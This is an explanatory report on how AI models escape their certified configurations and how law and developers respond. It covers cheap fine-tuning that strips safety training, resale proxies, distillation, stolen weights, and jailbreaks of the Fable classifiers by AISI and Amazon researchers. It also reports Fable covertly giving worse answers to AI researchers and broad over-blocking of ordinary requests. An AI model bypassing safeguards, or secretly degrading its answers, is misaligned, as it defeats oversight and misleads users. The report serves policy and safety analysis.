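# Access controls that keep safety-certified AI models separate from unrestricted access

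## What a safety certificate covers, and how a model gets outside it

Developers and governments use access controls to decide who may use an AI model, which version they may use, and who supervises that use. These controls matter for safety because testers examine one version of a model, with certain filters on and intended for certain customers, and their findings apply to that arrangement. The same model may behave quite differently in another arrangement.

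An early example is Llama 2-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023 after training it to refuse harmful requests. Meta published the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, so anyone could download and change it. Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version by retraining it. The computing cost less than $200, as Toh and Jain report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Meta's safety tests no longer applied to the researchers' copy, and Meta had no way to access it.

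A *certified configuration* is a model together with the safeguards, users and conditions under which it was tested and approved. *Unrestricted access* is use of a model without the safeguards, user checks or conditions that its approval depended on. Approval applies to a configuration, and one model can have several. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Unrestricted access can be legitimate, since a developer's own researchers may need it for their work. It becomes a problem when it reaches people the approvers did not consider.

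### Three meanings of "certified"

In this field, "certified" can mean a legal conformity assessment, a government test before release, or the developer's own decision to release.

A conformity assessment is a procedure from product law in which the maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements for its class before selling it. The EU AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems, and China has its own registration system for AI services.

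In the United States, the government tests frontier models, the most capable ones, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and prompting voluntary improvements, which falls short of approving a model. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that CAISI often tests a different version from the one customers get, and its results are little evidence of whether the customers' safeguards would hold.

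The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Section 3(c) gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models.

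The claim that a model "passed its safety tests" usually rests on the developer's own decision to release it. Companies make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy that sets how strong protections must be once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability in an area such as biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates containment measures, which guard the model against theft or escape, from deployment measures such as filters and usage monitoring, which guard against misuse. A release decision depends on both, because good filters don't make up for a poorly guarded model file.

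### How good the developers' frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the gap is in things that some competitor already does. The researchers partly accept, however, that a young industry was bound to do badly by the standards of nuclear operators.

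The median score for risk treatment, which covers containment and deployment measures, was 21%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also hedged major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and left unclear who had the final say. The scores are based on written commitments, and the researchers note that a company may do more or less than it promises.

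Companies have rewritten their frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller versions, but still concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Both groups of raters favour stricter rules, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if their views on regulation differed, but the complaint is specific enough to check against the documents. California's SB-53 adds some legal pressure by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

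### No general certificate exists

As of early December 2026, no independent body issues a general certificate that a frontier model is safe. Part of the reason is technical. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.

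Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers a company's process for managing AI risk, as Anda Bologa explains for the think tank CEPA. This includes who is responsible, how staff document decisions, and what happens when a problem emerges. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold the certification, and private audit firms carry out the inspections. It resembles a safety certificate for a model, but a company can hold it and still sell a model that people misuse every day.

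AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with tools, based on technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. The certificate does not cover other uses of the same model.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and has an obvious interest in stricter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need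 An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given CAISI's work, but the claim fits what the public gets to see fairly well. OpenAI, for example, has signed up four outside assessors under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but their reports are still to come.

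More schemes for independent checks may follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority that would certify auditors. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays this from The Information without confirming it. A bill in the US Congress would have a federal official license verification organisations and require very large developers to retain one (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Australia's government announced in November that it would make independent evaluation mandatory, but there is no draft law or starting date (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

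### Weights, APIs and classifiers

To see how a model gets outside its certified configuration, it helps to know where the parts of that configuration sit.

A model is essentially its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the outputs. At the usual precision of two bytes per number, the 70 billion weights of the Llama model above make a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file can run the model on suitable hardware and continue training it.

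Most customers of commercial developers use a model through an API, an interface that lets them send requests while the model file stays on the provider's servers. Toh and Jain list what this arrangement lets a provider do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. A developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, gives up all of these controls over every downloaded copy. The benefit is that people can run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, reproduce research, and audit the model without asking permission.

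Some safeguards are in a model's weights, and others run on the provider's servers. Safety training changes the weights to teach the model to refuse. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system on the provider's servers that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the risky ones. Someone who steals the weights gets the safety training but not the classifier, and safety training is fragile. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which around a hundred examples were enough to remove it, and others in which retraining on harmless data weakened it. A company that adapts an open model for customer service, with no bad intent, can therefore end up with something less safe than what the developer tested. Toh and Jain infer that a test of the original model tells little about its altered versions, which nobody has to test before using. The experiments used models far weaker than today's,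 but the inference depends only on retraining staying cheap.

### Five ways out

**Resale of access.** A customer with an approved account forwards other people's requests through it. A business that does this for a fee runs a reseller proxy. The weights stay where they were and the classifiers keep working, but the provider has vetted only the account holder and knows nothing about the people sending the requests. The usage logs then attribute those requests to the account holder. A dishonest proxy can also cheat buyers by advertising one model and answering with a cheaper one.

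In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The only things that leave the provider's servers are the answers it sells. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities but almost nothing else from the certified configuration. It has no classifiers, monitoring or user checks unless the developer adds them, and how far it refuses harmful requests depends on the developer's training. The people who tested the original have not tested this model.

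**Leaked or stolen weights.** Someone who obtains a model's weights this way can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or user checks, and the developer can't switch it off. That person is in the same position as someone who downloads open weights, except that the developer never decided to accept that risk. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill in Congress, lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside losing control of the model.

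**Bypassed safeguards.** A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. The safeguards fail, perhaps for a single conversation, while the user, the account and the weights may all be as the provider approved them. Toh and Jain also mention researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers retrain a model the provider hosts. That attack did deeper damage, but it took place on the provider's own servers, where the provider can detect it and cut off the account.

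**Insiders and contractors.** Some employees, contractors and outside testers need versions with fewer safeguards, or access to the weights, to do their jobs. If one of them uses that access for something else or passes it on, the certificate's condition on who uses the model and why is no longer met. Certification enlarges this group, because CAISI's evaluators receive models without their safeguards and OpenAI's new assessors can get source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). This is presumably why the White House order calls for protection against insider risk wherever a developer shares a model with the government.

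### Identity, custody and traceability

Three kinds of control address these routes. Identity controls establish who is asking. A strict form is verified access (some providers call it trusted access), in which a provider checks a user's identity and purpose before relaxing the safeguards for that user. This is the natural defence against resale, but it does less against insiders, whose identities are already known.

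Custody is control over who holds the weights, credentials and running copies of a model, from training to retirement. It is the main protection against theft and limits how much any one insider can reach.

Traceability is the ability to tell which model produced an output, or whose copy or account a leak came from. Account logs help provide it, as do fingerprints and watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model or its outputs that identify their source. Traceability does not stop anyone by itself, but without it, a provider that discovers a leak does not know whom to cut off.

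Toh and Jain propose making these controls stricter for more capable models. Anyone could use small teaching models anonymously, researchers would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, with every use recorded.

Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

- What did somebody approve, and for whom?
- How did the provider or the government keep it apart from unrestricted access?
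- How did it get out?
- Who noticed?
- Could anyone withdraw the access afterwards?

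## Certification in law: the EU AI Act and China's registration of AI services

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems before they go on sale, much as EU law does for lifts and pacemakers. Each approval covers one system for one stated use. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate, lighter rules that do not lead to a certificate. China instead requires companies to register many AI services offered to the public.

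Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside inspection under one of the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. It can also be high-risk if it serves one of the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the triage of emergency patients. A company can claim an exemption for an Annex III system by arguing that it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but it must write the argument down and still register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

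### The steps to a CE mark

Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system (or has someone develop it) and sells it under its own name. It has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Risk management (Article 9). The provider identifies the risks of the intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", reduces them, and tests the system against thresholds that it set beforehand. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
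2. Technical documentation (Article 11). The provider writes this before the sale, updates it, and keeps it for ten years.
3. Logging (Article 12). The system records events automatically, so that someone can later trace a malfunction or an important change. The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months.
4. Conformity assessment (Article 43). The provider, or an outside inspector, checks the system against the requirements.
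5. Declaration (Article 47). The provider states formally that the system complies.
6. CE marking (Article 48). The provider adds the mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.
7. Registration (Articles 49 and 71). The provider enters itself and most kinds of Annex III system in an EU database.
8. Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 73). The provider collects evidence on how the system performs and reports serious incidents. If the system stops complying, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20).

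For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without outside involvement. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, issues its own declaration and CE mark. A biometric system needs a notified body, an inspection firm that a government has designated, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. An Annex I product goes through the procedure in its own product law, which often involves a notified body. Only a notified body issues a certificate in the strict sense. The certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it earlier.

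The mark is also a weak barrier against copying or relabelling. For software it is digital, and Springlex's *Article 48 CE marking* (2024) reproduces the condition that users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. The mark shows that somebody vouched for the system, but not that a buyer's copy is still the one that was assessed.

Articles 9 to 15 do not require providers to check who their customers are. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, which should cover jailbreaks. The Act therefore covers the safeguards in a certified configuration and, through the instructions, the conditions of use, but leaves identity checks to the provider's judgement.

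### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them enjoys a presumption that its system complies, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. The main dates, as of December 2026, are these:

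| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
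| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

Lawmakers chose fixed dates this time, which apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has gained time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems. Because of the delay, any judgement of how the procedure works in practice is still a guess.

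### When a system changes hands

The EU AI Act deals with resale by placing duties on companies along the supply chain. An importer must check that the provider carried out the assessment, wrote the documentation, added the CE mark and appointed a representative in the EU (Article 23). A distributor must check for the mark, the declaration and the instructions (Article 24). Both must stop selling a system if they have good reason to think it does not comply. They must also make sure that "storage or transport conditions" do not affect a system's compliance, a requirement worded for physical goods.

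The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank or a hospital. Under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system has become dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. A public authority must also not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU database.

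Article 25 decides when somebody else takes over the provider's duties. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (though a contract can divide the duties differently);
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

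A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (Article 3(23)). Such a change requires a new assessment.

Once Article 25 applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the new provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* shows the old and new wording side by side. The earlier version imposed a general duty to cooperate, and the Omnibus specified that this includes providing adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Breaches now carry fines. A provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, so companies that sell general-purpose AI have an obvious reason to include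 that condition in their terms.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

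The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter asks signatories to secure their models well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access or unauthorised release stay acceptable. A signatory must write down which attackers its security should withstand, including outside criminals and its own insiders, and take measures to match. It does not have to reach a particular level on the numbered security scales that some companies use. For weights that are not public, the Code describes a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption in storage and in transit, and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device.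 It also covers background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

The security duty lasts until the company securely deletes the weights or publishes them. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model. But the strongest open models keep improving, so a model can lose its protection under the Code even if it hasn't changed.

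None of this amounts to certification, since no outside body has to approve a general-purpose model before its release and the model gets no CE mark. According to the Omnibus's preamble, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which is the benefit that comes with an official standard. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules after release. The Omnibus also gave the office powers over some of the products that companies build on their own models. These powers include inspections and daily penalties, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares them to those of competition regulators.

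### An example: a hospital triage system

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells software that helps emergency nurses decide how urgently a patient needs a doctor. A nurse enters the symptoms, the software sends them with fixed instructions to another company's general-purpose model through an API, and the model returns an urgency level.

Patient triage is an Annex III use. Suppose the software is also a medical device that needs an outside inspection, which puts it under Annex I as well. In such cases, the Omnibus requires the procedure for medical devices. A notified body examines the software and issues a certificate. The certified configuration is one version of the model with the vendor's fixed instructions, used by trained triage nurses for adult patients. A test shows that the system misses no more than 2% of the most urgent cases.

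#### The developer updates the model

The model's developer replaces the version behind the API. The vendor has changed nothing, but the hospital is now using a system that the notified body never examined.

The vendor is still the provider and is responsible for the result. If its original assessment provided for such updates and the new version stays within the agreed limits, the certificate remains valid. Otherwise, an update that affects compliance requires a new assessment. It seems a stretch to treat the developer as a "third party" that modified a high-risk system, and so became the provider under Article 25, when it changed its own model for all its customers at once. Article 25(4) is more useful because it requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. A careful vendor would use that agreement to require notice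 before every update.

The authorities cannot see the model swap. Article 12 requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, but the vendor can only log the version name the API reports and cannot check it directly. Supervision is also split between national authorities, which are responsible for the triage software, and the AI Office, which is responsible for the model.

Monitoring may not reveal the change quickly either. Suppose the hospital sees four of the most urgent cases a day, and the update doubles the share that the system misses, from 2% to 4%. Over a month of 120 such cases, the expected number of misses rises from 2.4 to 4.8. But the old system would have produced five or more misses in roughly one month out of ten by chance, so a month of data from one hospital is weak evidence of a change. The vendor would do better to rerun its certification test through the API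 every day. With 2,000 urgent cases in the test, misses would rise from about 40 to about 80, and the vendor would detect the change within a day.

#### A reseller finds another use

A reseller offers the triage software to health insurers, who use it to estimate how expensive an applicant will be. This change of intended purpose counts as a substantial modification, so the reseller becomes the provider and needs its own documentation, assessment, declaration, CE mark and database entry. The original vendor has to supply documentation and access but is not the provider of the insurance version.

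The second approval may be easier to get than the first. Risk assessment for health insurance is an Annex III use, so the reseller can do the conformity assessment itself, whereas a notified body had to inspect the same software when it was a medical device.

If the reseller tells nobody, the misuse is hard to spot. The software still carries a genuine CE mark, and the queries the vendor receives from an insurer may look much like a hospital's. The insurer is best placed to notice, because the instructions for use describe an emergency ward. But only public bodies must reject systems missing from the EU database, and the original entry would look fine at a glance anyway.

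#### Staff go straight to the model

A nurse who finds the certified software slow might type the symptoms into the model developer's ordinary chat product instead. The weights may be identical, but the vendor's instructions, tests and logs do not cover that use.

The vendor is not responsible for this. The developer has general duties for the model, but nobody designed those duties with triage in mind. If the hospital's managers adopt the practice, they have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and the hospital becomes the provider. It would then have to document and assess somebody else's chatbot, which is hardly realistic. The position is less clear if one nurse does it against the rules. The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use does not cover a nurse on shift, but it is doubtful whether a hospital "uses" a system under its authority when it has forbidden staff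 to use it.

In this case a regulator may have nothing to find, because the hospital has no log, the database has no entry, and the developer's records contain only what looks like an ordinary medical question. The authorities would probably learn of it only after a patient was harmed.

### Does a fixed certificate suit a changing model?

*How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain* notes that modern AI systems are rarely static. Companies update them, put them to new uses, and assemble them from models, cloud services and data that other companies supply. This makes it hard to say when a change creates new legal duties, and for whom. A certificate valid for up to five years seems poorly suited to models that developers replace every few months.

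The Act provides two ways to handle this. The first is the predetermined change, which a provider can describe in its documentation and have assessed at the start. The provider must then list the change in the instructions for use (Article 13). For example, the triage vendor could write that it will move to newer versions of the model as long as each one passes the original test with no more than 2% of urgent cases missed. Changes that follow the plan do not count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) confirms this only for systems that go on learning after sale, but the definition in Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes in any system, so the vendor could probably rely on that definition.

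The other answer is monitoring after sale, which catches problems that no plan covered. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make such a template binding so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but this will make the plans harder for authorities to compare.

These answers work well for a company that trains its own model, because it decides when the model changes and can test it first. They work less well for a product built on another company's model. The vendor can write a good plan, but the developer decides when to update the model and when to retire the old version, possibly without telling anyone. The vendor most needs a fixed version and a promise of notice before changes, and the Act leaves both to the contract.

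The transitional rules may also give providers a reason not to improve old, mediocre systems. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly (Article 111(2)). One unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The text does not specify whether putting a new model behind the API counts as a change of "design".

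### China: registering the service

China's main rules are based on the service a company offers to the public, while the EU's are based on intended use. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies jointly issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for generative AI services) in 2023, and they took effect on 15 August that year. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

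Article 17 requires a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, as 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, written for the law firm Han Kun. The provider must also keep the filing up to date and cancel it when the service ends. Much of the assessment concerns what the model says. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It also called for companies that build on another firm's model to choose one registered with the authorities.

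Applications that reach a registered model through an API follow a simpler procedure, in which local offices record them. By 30 June 2025 the national regulator had registered 439 services, and local offices had recorded 233 such applications, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The Chinese authorities can therefore see which companies build on a registered model. The EU's rules do not guarantee this, because the EU database lists only high-risk systems and systems whose providers have argued that they are not high-risk.

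The registration rules have also given officials a simple ground for acting against relays, which are sites and apps that pass users' questions to a foreign model. Officials need to show only that the service lacks the required approval, not that the model is dangerous. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. 解 and 赵 report that the store told developers they lacked the licences required under earlier rules on synthetic content.

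Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT on the mainland* that China's national regulator and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024, and that the regulator publicly named some that had offered access to ChatGPT. OpenAI was also closing off access, and the US government has since restricted some American models through export controls.

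Later campaigns were much larger, but their figures are less informative about relays. Shanghai's regulator made unregistered AI services one of six targets in a campaign that began in April 2025. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) summarises an official statement that listed more than 820,000 posts removed, over 1,400 accounts penalised and about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents taken down. The first phase of the national campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to the regulator's count reported in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. These totals combine relays with apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone voices, and the regulators did not say how many of each they found.

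Registration applies only to services that companies offer to the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and professional bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A triage tool that a Chinese hospital gave only to its own nurses would probably not need registration under these Measures, but a website that let patients ask the same model the same questions probably would.

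## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also separate approved from unrestricted access on its own, by putting different software around the same model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Fable has classifiers that block most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and Mythos lets some of those requests through.

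In April, Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, and said that wider access would depend on better safeguards. The public version came out less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

The same weights have more than two configurations. According to its launch post, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners the model without the cyber safeguards and planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says some testers also used a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model refuse.

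The restrictions cover abilities well beyond those of Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the models tried to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, with some of its usual defences missing. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

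### What happens to a request

Suppose a Fable user asks for help breaking into a company's network. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens this conversation along with all other traffic. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model examines it more closely, and the two verdicts together determine whether Fable may answer. The second model presumably takes too much computation to run on everything.

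If the system blocks the request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. The API by default refuses and returns a category that explains the block, but developers can choose to have an Opus model answer automatically. This fallback makes false alarms less annoying, and an attacker who triggers the classifier gets only a model that was already generally available.

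At launch, Anthropic had Fable give deliberately worse answers to people who asked for help building frontier language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash from AI researchers, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days. Hidden changes like this matter for certification because a researcher who unknowingly tests a weakened model cannot tell which configuration the results describe.

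The classifiers also cover attempts at distillation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published a description of what they should and should not block:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until there are better controls on who is asking |
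| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. A classifier processes only the text, so it can't determine who sent it or whether the target's owner gave permission. Fable therefore blocks both requests, and the tester has to apply for verified access.

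### How well the filters held

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that counts justified blocks and false alarms together. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8. The filter was broad enough that when Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?", the question went to Opus 4.8.

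The company also reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks. Details in the system card weaken this evidence. The public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and Fable was only in a smaller private one. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, an average of about 36 seconds each, so most cannot have been very elaborate. Participants in the public competition found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private competition succeeded. Participants in both lacked API access, so they could not automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

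AISI's test is more informative because its experts tested the final launch safeguards and did not work for Anthropic. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably to the end of a long one. AISI called these results interim and warned against using these times to compare the strength of Fable's safeguards with that of other models' safeguards.

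Two other tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic built an automated attacker from Opus 4.7 that could send up to 400 messages and start again after a block. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. Because the older models could do most of the tasks, Fable's failures mostly reflect the filter. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, but the firm needed five days to adapt a technique used against an earlier version of the safeguards.

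Anthropic set itself roughly this standard. It expected the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. That seems achievable but modest for a filter on a model sold to the general public, and it depends on Anthropic noticing the attack in time.

### The Amazon bypass and the safety margin

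Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers used prompts to get around Fable's cyber safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes giving the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

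The retest is good evidence that these outputs did little harm. It is weaker evidence on whether the technique would have worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, which is what a government would most want to know. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-class abilities. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing office, tried the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Both claims come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting the model back on sale.

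Anthropic explains the episode with what it calls a *safety margin*. A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic deliberately sets that threshold low, so the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A small jailbreak then unblocks only requests in this margin, which are of little use to an attacker, while the truly dangerous ones stay blocked. Fable's margin was larger than any earlier Claude model's, and Anthropic says the Amazon bypass fell within it.

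Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier on, so it does not estimate how many attacks in general the classifier stops.

### A scale for jailbreaks

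The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to answer that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
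- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if it seems too low for the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The Amazon bypass would probably get CJS-0 for this reason, if Anthropic's retests are right.

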